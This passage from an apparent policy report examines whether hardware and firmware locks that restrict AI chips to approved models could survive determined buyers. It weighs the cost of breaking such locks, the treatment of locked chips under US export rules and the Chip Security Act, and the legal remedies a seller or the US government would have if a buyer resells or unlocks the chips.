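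Manufacturers sometimes repair such flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, released starting in December 2025, for a different weakness that also required physical access. AMD issued them as an extra precaution, although it considered the attack outside the product's stated protection.

### Can the seller find altered chips?

Tamper resistance makes a chip difficult to alter, while tamper evidence makes an alteration leave a trace. Ansari compares tamper evidence with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For chips, he suggests inspections, examination of their cross-sections, and checks for discrepancies in a register of where every chip should be.

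Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If the buyer has altered a share q of the chips and inspectors examine m chosen at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about

(1 − q)ᵐ

If the buyer has altered 10,000 of a million chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If it has altered only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent (author's arithmetic). These figures assume that an examination always reveals an alteration and that the buyer presents all its chips. A buyer could claim that the altered ones had failed and been thrown away, so the register's rules would have to make buyers return broken chips.

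Inspection works best against attacks that alter each chip physically, which are already the hardest to carry out on a large order. Breaking the lock in software leaves no mark on the silicon. A signed report from the chip might show that it is running the wrong firmware, but only if the buyer hasn't learned to forge such reports.

The threat of discovery can be added to the test. If p is the chance of discovery and L is what the buyer would then lose, breaking the lock pays when

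F + cN + pL < vN

In the cheap case in the table, the buyer would gain $4.89 billion after costs. If the chance of discovery were 50%, L would have to exceed about $9.8 billion to deter the buyer. That is roughly the price of another million chips at $10,000 each, so the loss of future deliveries might be enough, unless an embargo has already stopped them.

### Repairs and updates

A seller can also threaten to withdraw support. When devices for running unauthorised software on the PlayStation 3 appeared, Sony warned in its *Important Access to the PlayStation Network and Access to Qriocity Services Notice* (2011) that using them voided the console's guarantee and broke the terms of its online network. Petrie suggests that chip owners might have to install licensing firmware to keep their warranty, or to keep favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips.

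These threats are weaker against a buyer with a million chips. It can order spares at the start or take parts from failed chips, and its engineers can learn to do repairs. It can also refuse an update that fixes a flaw it can use, since an approved-model check with no expiry date keeps working on the old firmware.

An operating licence that expires removes that choice. CNAS notes that such licences force owners to keep updating their chips, so the manufacturer can repair flaws after the sale. Before issuing the next licence, the seller could demand a signed report of the chip's current firmware version, but the seller would have to repair any flaw in the licence check before the buyer learned to exploit it. No update can repair a flaw in code permanently built into the chip, which is why the Xbox One break cannot be patched.

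### The value of delay

A lock that eventually fails may still achieve much of what the seller wanted. Suppose the $5,000 value of an unlocked chip is spread over five years of use, at $1,000 a year. A buyer who breaks the lock after three years gains only $2,000 a chip, so the seller has denied it 60 per cent of the value. At that point, breaking the lock is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2,000 a chip. In the cheap case it costs $110 a chip, so it would be worthwhile until about 40 days before the end of the chips' useful life.

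Nvidia's mining limit benefited from this kind of delay by luck. Ethereum ended GPU mining on 15 September 2022, about four months after miners had fully unlocked the cards. Nvidia then appeared to remove the limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. For most of its life, though, the limit had denied miners only the last 20 to 30 per cent of the cards' mining speed.

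Petrie proposed using firmware licensing first and selling chips with stronger hardware protection two to four years later. The firmware would then have to hold only until the better chips arrived, although the chips already sold would keep the weaker lock.

The value of a delay depends on what the seller fears. Developers of leading models need the newest chips, so a lock that held for three years could keep a buyer from using the locked chips for that work. Military paperwork doesn't need a leading model, so a chip that an army unlocked after five years would still be useful until it failed.

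## Do export rules give credit for a locked chip?

Current US export rules treat a locked chip like any other, so even a lock that works brings a US seller little benefit. The rules classify a chip mainly by how much arithmetic it can do and how large it is. A GPU that could run only a tax-advice model would fall into the same category as one that could run any model. A hardwired chip may fall outside that category, but only because its arithmetic is hard to count.

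### How the rules measure a chip

The US export control list gives each kind of item a code. Category 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

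A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Counted this way, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

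Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips instead of one powerful chip. A data-centre chip belongs in 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
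| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* summarizes a February 2025 correction to the category and lists the same thresholds. The November 2026 rule mainly covers remote access to computing power and still relies on 3A090 and TPP. National Law Review's summary of it mentions no change to the thresholds.

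For comparison, an Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, based on a conversion in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Its TPP would be the same if Nvidia added a perfect approved-model check.

### Where would the HC1 fall?

Taalas doesn't appear to have published a TPP for the HC1, but its claimed speed allows a rough estimate. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second, and each token takes about 8 billion multiplications, one for each weight. That makes 136 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second, or 272 trillion operations if the additions are counted separately. The estimates below are this report's own and use the chip's area of 815 square millimetres.

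| Bit length | Estimated TPP | Performance density | Category at that TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 1,100 | 1.3 | None |
| 8 | about 2,200 | 2.7 | None |
| 16 | about 4,350 | 5.3 | 3A090.b |

Bit length matters a great deal. Most of the HC1's weights have only 3 bits, but the rule uses the bit length of the longer number in each multiplication, and the inputs may well be longer than the weights. If the inputs have 8 bits, the chip is only about 10 per cent below the 2,400 threshold.

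These figures are a lower bound if the rule counts the chip's multiplications in the ordinary way, because TPP is based on a chip's theoretical maximum speed and the estimate uses the 17,000 tokens a second that one user gets. The estimate also leaves out the multiplications that relate tokens to one another.

The theoretical peak could be much higher than the estimate. A user's next token can't start until the previous one is finished, so only one of the model's 32 layers is at work for that user at any moment. If every layer has its own multiplying circuits, the chip could in principle work on tokens for 32 users at once. Its TPP would then be up to about 35,000 at 4 bits, more than twice that of an H100. If the layers share their circuits, the peak would be much closer to the estimate.

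A second uncertainty could lower the figure. The definition describes a multiplication, A × B, followed by an addition. In a hardwired chip B never changes, and a circuit that multiplies by a fixed number can be much simpler than a general multiplier. The design by Liu and colleagues needs only 16 multiplications for each artificial neuron, and Pai's needs none. A manufacturer could argue that such a chip performs hardly any multiply-accumulate operations. A regulator could answer that the chip produces the same result as a GPU that performs all of them, and that the result is what matters for export control.

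The manufacturer would need an official ruling before shipping a million chips. The need would be more urgent for the next generation. An HC2 with 20 billion weights and the HC1's speed would have a TPP of at least 2,700 at 4 bits (author's estimate), which is above the 2,400 threshold, so it would fall into 3A090.b unless it were far larger than the HC1.

If the HC1 is below the thresholds, a seller can export it without a 3A090 licence, although other controls on particular buyers and uses still apply. The rules would treat a chip with a military model in its circuits the same way.

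### Does anything depend on the model?

None of the tests in 3A090 concerns which models a chip can run. Besides TPP and area, the tests cover the chip's manufacturing process, its transistor count and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

The manufacturing test could cover a hardwired chip that the TPP test does not. The rules presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process belongs in 3A090.a. An approved company can rebut that presumption by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The HC1 has 53 billion, many of which only store weights. AMD could probably rely instead on its status as a trusted designer, in which case its own TPP calculation would count.

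A buyer country that wanted to design its own hardwired chip would have more trouble. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and many countries under older restrictions. According to National Law Review, such a designer generally needs US approval or authorisation. A chip that contained only a model of the national language would face the same presumption as a GPU.

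The closest the export rules come to distinguishing between models is an exclusion in the November rule's controls on remote access. It covers computing power used only for certain commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show a customer next. A company has to file a notice with BIS to use the exclusion. The rule treats some AI work as harmless enough to exempt, but it relies on the company's declaration, not on anything in the chip.

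A lock could still help a seller informally. BIS reviews licence applications for the five newly controlled countries case by case and considers the effect on US national security, so an applicant could argue that a locked chip is less dangerous. But the factors that National Law Review lists don't include security features, so the applicant couldn't know in advance how much the lock would count.

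The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has already linked easier treatment to a chip's technical properties. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Those properties describe how powerful the chip is. To give credit for a lock, the bureau would also have to judge how well the lock works, which is much harder to determine from a data sheet.

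### The 2023 request for technical solutions

In its October 2023 rule, BIS invited proposals for technical solutions that could exempt chips otherwise covered by 3A090 and 4A090. It was interested in ways to prevent buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train large models with dangerous capabilities.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND took up the request in a January 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, and examined two mechanisms. The first was offline licensing, the kind of operating licence that Petrie also proposed. The second, called a fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer could run models on each group, but training a large model across thousands of chips would be very slow.

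Neither mechanism checks which model is running, because the request was about training. An inference-only hardwired chip addresses that concern more fully than either mechanism, since nobody can train a new base model on it. But the request didn't cover keeping a finished model out of military offices, and a chip that met the request could still run any model small enough for the group.

The 2023 request hasn't led to a general exemption for locked chips. National Law Review's account of the November 2026 rule describes none.

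### Conditional export controls

Tao Burga, a fellow at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, has proposed how such an exemption might work. Under his proposal, published on rebuilding.tech, the restrictions on a chip would depend partly on its security features. BIS would specify what a chip had to achieve and let manufacturers decide how.

Burga applied this to the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders, which let each company in a partly restricted country import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Burga thought smugglers could exploit it easily, because setting up a shell company takes only days and a few thousand dollars. He proposed cutting the limit in less trusted countries to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, but keeping the old limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

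To earn the certificate, a chip would have to become much less useful for certain forbidden activities, or let BIS verify that it hadn't moved to a forbidden destination, or both. Among those activities, the draft specifically mentions training powerful models. The security features would also have to resist tampering or show evidence of it, and be costly to defeat. As an example, Burga suggests a cost proportional to the number of chips altered. In the earlier cost test, this means a high cost per chip, c, and not just an expensive first break, F.

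A hardwired chip would do well on the tampering requirement, because a buyer who wants different base weights has to replace every chip. It also couldn't be used to train new base models. However, Burga's draft definition of a certified chip also mentions reducing the misuse of chips for large-scale inference, and large-scale inference is what the HC1 does best. An official would have to decide whether fixing the model reduced the risk enough, given how much office work the model could do for an army.

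Manufacturers would have to prove that their features worked, for instance by paying outside experts to attack them, because Burga thinks BIS lacks the money and staff to do all the testing. One certificate would cover all chips of the same design. Exporters would report any successful tampering, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

Burga limits the risk by tightening the rules for ordinary chips and leaving them unchanged for certified ones, so buyers would get no more chips than before even if a certified feature turned out to be easy to defeat. He would not use certificates to sell chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might get round the features. His proposal would therefore suit buyers that the seller partly trusts, but not those it regards as opponents.

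He cites as precedent a 2016 exemption for exports of sensitive data protected by strong encryption. Large cloud providers now advertise that they meet its standard. But a lock that has to withstand attacks by the chip's own owner would be harder to certify than encryption.

The November 2026 rule removed the Low Processing Performance exception, which Burga's amendment would have changed. BIS could still use the same idea in its new licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which were on Burga's list of less trusted countries. It could, for example, promise faster decisions for certified chips.

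### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Congress is considering a more limited control, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal when chips have been smuggled, mainly to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November.

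In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little in the negotiations.

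*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is the version that one of the text's sponsors offered in June. It would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips in 3A090 and related categories within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo or to another country the department names.

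The mechanism doesn't have to be built into the chip. Regular inspections or stock checks at the buyer's site would qualify, as would a trusted company's confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, or a signal-based location check like those described earlier. The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

The HC1 would be covered if it fell under 3A090. It might be covered even if it didn't, because the text also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". A regulator could use that phrase to avoid arguing about how to count fixed multiplications.

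### Does the Act reach beyond location?

The Act would not require a model lock. Under one clause, nothing in the Act directs the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. An approved-model check also limits what a chip can do, so the clause would cover it. The Act also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

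This wording doesn't require functional limits or forbid them. Another line preserves the department's existing powers under export law, so if those powers allow BIS to make a model lock a condition of a licence, BIS could still do so under the Act.

The Act's later stages are less clear. Within two years, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Running a forbidden model could count as unauthorised use. An earlier marked-up version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced that phrase with "diversion" where it states the study's aims. The June 2026 text keeps this narrower wording for the aims but still uses the broad phrase in its list of methods to examine. The department could therefore study model locks, but a manufacturer would have good grounds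 to object if it cited the Act alone to require them.

The study would have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. This would help anyone considering a model lock, since no existing certificate includes such an estimate.

### Supporters and chip makers

Supporters mainly cite smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Chinese AI depends heavily on American technology and illegal purchases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that his committee cited charges brought in March 2026 against three people for allegedly conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The charges support the argument for knowing where chips are, but they don't show what lawful buyers run on them.

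The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

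Nvidia's later actions are better evidence that some tracking is feasible. In late 2026 it said it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where GPUs are during US government audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This shows that tracking can work when customers cooperate, but not that it would still work if a buyer tried to deceive Nvidia.

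Some critics want the Act to be stricter. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. The main deadline has also grown from 180 days to a year. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes.

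### Could the Act lead to credit for locked chips?

The bill first introduced in the US Senate included a finding that chip security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June 2026 text would require the Commerce Department to send Congress a report within 210 days of enactment, including any recommendations for looser rules on where chips with security mechanisms may go.

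If the Act became law in December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027. Its recommendations would concern mechanisms for detecting smuggling and would not change any rule by themselves. But the department would have to consult chip companies, security experts and the public while preparing the report, and a manufacturer could use that consultation to argue for credit for a model lock.

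## Who can act if the buyer breaks the conditions of sale?

A lock does little to help a US seller under export rules, but those rules give the US government some power over a chip after delivery, including against later owners. The seller also has rights under private law, mainly through the contract of sale, but it can usually enforce them only against the first owner.

### How export law follows a chip

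The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules for commercial goods, apply to US-made goods wherever they are. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need a licence just as the original sale did. Giving the chip a new user or a new use within the same foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)", which can also need a licence.

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence. The exporter has to pass them on in writing to the people they bind, and BIS can require a written acknowledgement. BIS could probably require a civilian buyer to run only approved models in this way. Running any other model would then breach the licence as well as any contract. No current rule requires BIS to impose such a condition, so BIS would have to add it to each licence individually.

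A chip made abroad can still fall under US law. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the foreign direct product rules can extend the EAR to a product with no US content if it was directly produced with US software, technology or essential factory equipment. One of these rules applies worldwide to chips in category 3A090. According to National Law Review, such a chip remains covered after it is built into a foreign-made server.

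The 3A090 rule would not cover a hardwired chip that falls below its thresholds. If a foreign company also designed and made the chip with little US content, US export law might not apply to it at all.

### The military end-use rule

The EAR's military end-use rule is the closest legal equivalent to the limit in Falk's example. It requires a licence for listed goods, including many ordinary integrated circuits, if the exporter knows they are for a military use or user in a few countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Myanmar. Military users include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies. Military use includes supporting the operation, maintenance or repair of military equipment.

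The test of who uses the chip avoids the need to tell a military model from a civilian one, because an army is a military user whatever model it runs. But if a health ministry keeps the chips and processes the army's documents on them, whether the use is military depends on the documents. Summarising maintenance reports on tanks would probably count, but writing letters to retired soldiers probably wouldn't. An investigator would need to know what the ministry had processed, and the chip may keep no record of it.

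Most countries that might buy locked chips aren't on the list. The clause on military end use in European Union law is similarly limited to countries under an arms embargo. For a buyer such as Indonesia or Brazil, BIS would generally have to write a ban on military use into the licence.

### Conditions on H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has attached detailed conditions to sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, offers case-by-case review only to exporters who certify that they meet these conditions.

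The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon uses or users, and that no military user will get remote access. It must send BIS the customer's procedures for checking its own clients and describe the physical security at the site. It must also list any planned remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other named places.

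Two conditions concern models and apply if the buyer rents out computing power. Neither the buyer nor its clients may pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. A model lock would instead restrict which models the chips can run, but these conditions show that BIS is willing to regulate what a buyer does with weights.

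An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from every shipment. It checks computing power, memory and data-transfer speeds against the application. The same laboratory could check that a lock was present and working, but the rule doesn't require this. In any case, a test before export can't show what happens to the chip afterwards.

The conditions also cost the seller money. Chips made in Asia have to enter the United States for testing, and Mondaq (2026) reports a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips bound for foreign customers. For each product, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of that sold to US customers. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports to China from other countries.

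### Chips already installed

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates what owners do with chips they already have. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved, and data centres that share their work count as one. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit.

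The requirement can also arise years after the sale, because the rule treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A data centre that later goes over the limit therefore needs authorisation even if it bought its chips second-hand, because the control applies to whoever possesses them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the deadline is 17 February 2027 (author's arithmetic).

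When a sale needs no licence, the rule still requires the seller to tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need one. The seller must also collect information about how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt first.

A ministry in Malaysia could replace its hospital model with a military one and still comply with the November rule, as long as it kept the computing power for its own country. Holland & Knight mention one case in which models matter, because BIS also counts access a data centre gives to a permitted customer if that customer is training or providing models for a restricted company.

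For a model lock, the rule is mainly useful as a precedent. It requires permission to change an item's use after delivery, and the government could similarly require permission to change the model a chip runs.

### Does BIS have this power?

WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly authorises every part of the November rule. BIS had previously advised that the EAR didn't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but it issued the rule even though Congress hasn't passed the bill.

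BIS also claims that part of the restriction already existed. It now reads a 2023 control as covering chips supplied to a foreign data centre if a restricted company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

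A company would have few ways to challenge the rule, because Congress has exempted export controls from the statute that companies normally use to challenge regulations. It would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A condition on models would be easier to defend if BIS attached it to the licence for a physical chip, because the bureau's power to license exports of goods isn't in doubt.

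### What can the government do after delivery?

The simplest sanction is to refuse further licences. Losing those licences makes up most of L, the loss from discovery in the earlier cost test, but the refusal does not affect chips that are already running.

BIS can also put a buyer on the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all goods under the EAR. It can do this without first winning a court case, as long as officials have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Government bodies can be listed too. In March 2021, after the military coup in Myanmar, BIS added the country's ministries of defence and home affairs.

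Listing can cut a buyer off from more than one supplier, because sellers in other countries must also comply when the EAR cover their goods. A large ministry might lose access to servers and network equipment as well as chips. But a small defence company could avoid the restrictions by setting up a new company that isn't listed. BIS tried to prevent this in 2025 with a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to affiliates, including companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it.

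A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties work best against people and companies with US assets, which usually means the seller. In July 2025, for example, the US design-software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

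A foreign buyer with no US assets can ignore a fine, though its managers might be arrested if they travelled. Courts in the buyer's country won't normally enforce US export law for the US government, and some governments have openly resisted it. In 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. The United States dropped the restrictions that November.

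Under the November rule, the Commerce Department could also use import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threat might persuade a government to police its own companies, but it is less useful when the government itself broke the condition.

None of these sanctions returns a chip or switches it off, and the government can impose them only if it learns of the breach. Mondaq reported in January 2026 that Congress was about to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on the use and users of advanced chips. Ten million dollars is 0.1 per cent of the price of a million chips at $10,000 each (author's arithmetic).

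### Why patents don't help the seller

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Under the doctrine of patent exhaustion, a chip maker loses that right over each chip it sells, so it cannot sue for patent infringement when someone uses the chip for a forbidden purpose.

The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to computer chips in *Quanta v. LG* (2008). LG owned patents on ways of managing data in a computer and had licensed Intel to make and sell products that used them. The licence expressly gave Intel's customers no right to combine those products with non-Intel parts. Quanta, a Taiwanese computer maker, did so anyway, and LG sued it for patent infringement. The court ruled unanimously for Quanta because Intel's sales were authorised and its chips embodied the essential parts of the patents, which left LG with no patent rights to enforce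 against the buyer.

*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) resembles the case of a locked chip even more closely. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. A microchip on each cartridge blocked refilling. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, got around the microchips and resold the cartridges. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. The Supreme Court held that selling an item ends the seller's patent rights in it, whatever restrictions the seller places on the sale.

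The court applied the same rule to cartridges that Lexmark had first sold abroad, with one justice dissenting on that point. A US chip maker therefore can't preserve its US patent rights by delivering the chips in another country. Those rights wouldn't cover a foreign laboratory's use of the chips anyway, because a US patent generally applies only within the United States. The seller would need a patent in the buyer's country, where the exhaustion rules may differ. Japan's Supreme Court, for example, held in 1997 that a patent owner could keep some control over later imports by agreeing on it with the buyer and marking the product clearly.

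Exhaustion doesn't allow the buyer to make copies of the chip. It also wouldn't protect a manufacturer that had a licence to make chips for one market and knowingly sold them in another, because the patent owner never authorised those sales. But a ministry that buys a locked chip from its maker has made an authorised purchase, even if it plans to break its promises.

### What does a contract add?

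Lexmark lost only its patent claim. The Supreme Court noted that the company might still have contract rights against the customers who had made the promises. A chip seller could also have the ministry agree in the contract not to resell the chips, remove the lock or run unapproved models.

A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so a company that buys the chips from the ministry has promised the seller nothing. The seller can require the ministry to obtain the same promises from any later buyer, but a ministry that is already breaking the contract may not bother. In many countries the seller could sue a later buyer, but it would have to prove that the buyer knew about the resale ban and persuaded the ministry to break it.

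Firmware licences are another way to reach later owners. The seller can keep the copyright in the firmware and require each new owner to accept licence terms before installing an update. An owner who avoids updates or installs altered firmware never accepts the terms.

The seller also has to show what the breach cost it, even though it has already received the full price of the chips. It can't easily claim the profit from a lost sale to an army if export law would have forbidden that sale. A contract can avoid this problem by fixing a sum in advance for each chip that the buyer resells or unlocks. US courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish.

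### Is unlocking a chip illegal?

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and forbids trade in tools for doing so. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device without proving a loss.

Unlike copy protection on a console, which keeps out pirated games, an approved-model check keeps out models that the buyer may be entitled to use. The seller would therefore have to argue that the check protects the chip's own firmware. Lexmark made a similar argument about its printer software and lost in 2004. The appeals court held that Lexmark's cartridge check didn't control access to the software, because anyone who owned the printer could read the software from the printer's memory. A chip seller would have a better case if it encrypted the firmware.

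Another appeals court held the same year that bypassing a measure breaks the law only if it has some connection to copyright infringement. A third rejected that requirement in 2010, so the result could depend on where in the United States the seller sued. The government also grants exemptions every three years, including one that lets people unlock their phones to run other lawful software.

A larger obstacle is that US copyright law generally doesn't cover acts that take place entirely abroad, so a foreign army that unlocks its own chips in its own country hasn't broken the Act. But someone who sells unlocking tools to US customers might break it, even from another country. For example, the United States convicted Team Xecuter's salesperson, a Canadian, after his arrest in the Dominican Republic.

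Many other countries have similar laws because a 1996 international copyright treaty requires them. The seller could sue there, but a local judge would have to decide whether the lock protected a copyrighted work or only restricted the use of a machine.

### Suing a foreign government

A ministry, unlike a company, can claim immunity from lawsuits in US courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives this immunity to other countries and their agencies unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an activity is commercial depends on its type, not its purpose, so even a contract to buy army boots or bullets is commercial. A contract to buy chips for hospitals would be commercial too.

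The seller can better protect itself by having the ministry waive immunity in the contract or agree to arbitration, in which private judges chosen by the two sides decide the dispute. More than 170 countries have joined a convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions.

Collecting an award is harder than winning it. In 2015 arbitrators ordered Antrix, a company owned by the Indian state, to pay more than $560 million for cancelling a satellite contract with Devas, an Indian company. Ten years later the US Supreme Court ruled for the Devas side on a preliminary question about whether American courts could hear the attempt to enforce the award, but the ruling didn't end the case.

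US law also protects much of a foreign state's property from seizure, including military property and, usually, property the state doesn't use for business. A seller is therefore unlikely to get a court order to take chips out of a public hospital. The seller would have better prospects if it held a deposit from the buyer or a guarantee from a bank outside the buyer's country.

### A ministry resells its chips

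Suppose a US company sells 10,000 locked GPUs to a health ministry in a country that needs a US licence for them but isn't under an arms embargo. The licence and the contract forbid reselling the chips or running unapproved models on them. Two years later the ministry sells 2,000 of the chips for $20 million to a defence firm in the same country. The firm's engineers install altered firmware and use the chips to analyse drone footage.

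The resale is an in-country transfer without a licence, because the chips have a new user and a new use within the same country. The defence firm may also have broken US law, because the EAR forbid anyone to buy or use goods they know are the subject of a violation.

| Who acts | Against whom | Where | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Ministry | BIS, through licensing decisions and penalties | Transfer without a licence and breach of its conditions |
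| US government | Defence firm | BIS, or a US criminal court | Buying and using chips it knew had changed hands illegally |
| US government | Seller | BIS, or a US court | Only its own violations, such as ignoring signs of the resale |
| Seller | Ministry | Arbitration, or the court named in the contract | Breach of the resale ban |
| Seller | Defence firm | Courts in the firm's country | Copying the firmware, bypassing the lock, or persuading the ministry to break its contract |

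BIS could fine the ministry up to $40 million, twice the value of the transfer, but would have little chance of collecting. It could do more by refusing licences for the ministry's future orders. It would probably put the defence firm on the Entity List, which would make it harder for the firm to buy parts and to sell products that rely on US components.

The seller's best claim is against the ministry. If the contract set a payment of $5,000 for each resold chip, the seller could ask for $10 million without proving its loss. The ministry would still have gained from the resale, because it received twice that amount. To remove the gain, the payment would have to be at least $10,000 a chip, and more if the ministry expected not to be caught or to avoid paying.

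The most practical claim against the defence firm may be for copyright in the firmware. Selling a chip doesn't give later owners the right to alter its software and copy the result onto 2,000 other chips, and most countries protect foreign software under their own copyright law. A local court might order the firm to stop using the altered firmware, but it would be ruling against a defence supplier from its own country, and the government could object on security grounds. A US patent claim would fail, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act wouldn't cover work done in the firm's own laboratory. If the firm ran a version of Llama, Meta might have a separate claim under its model licence.

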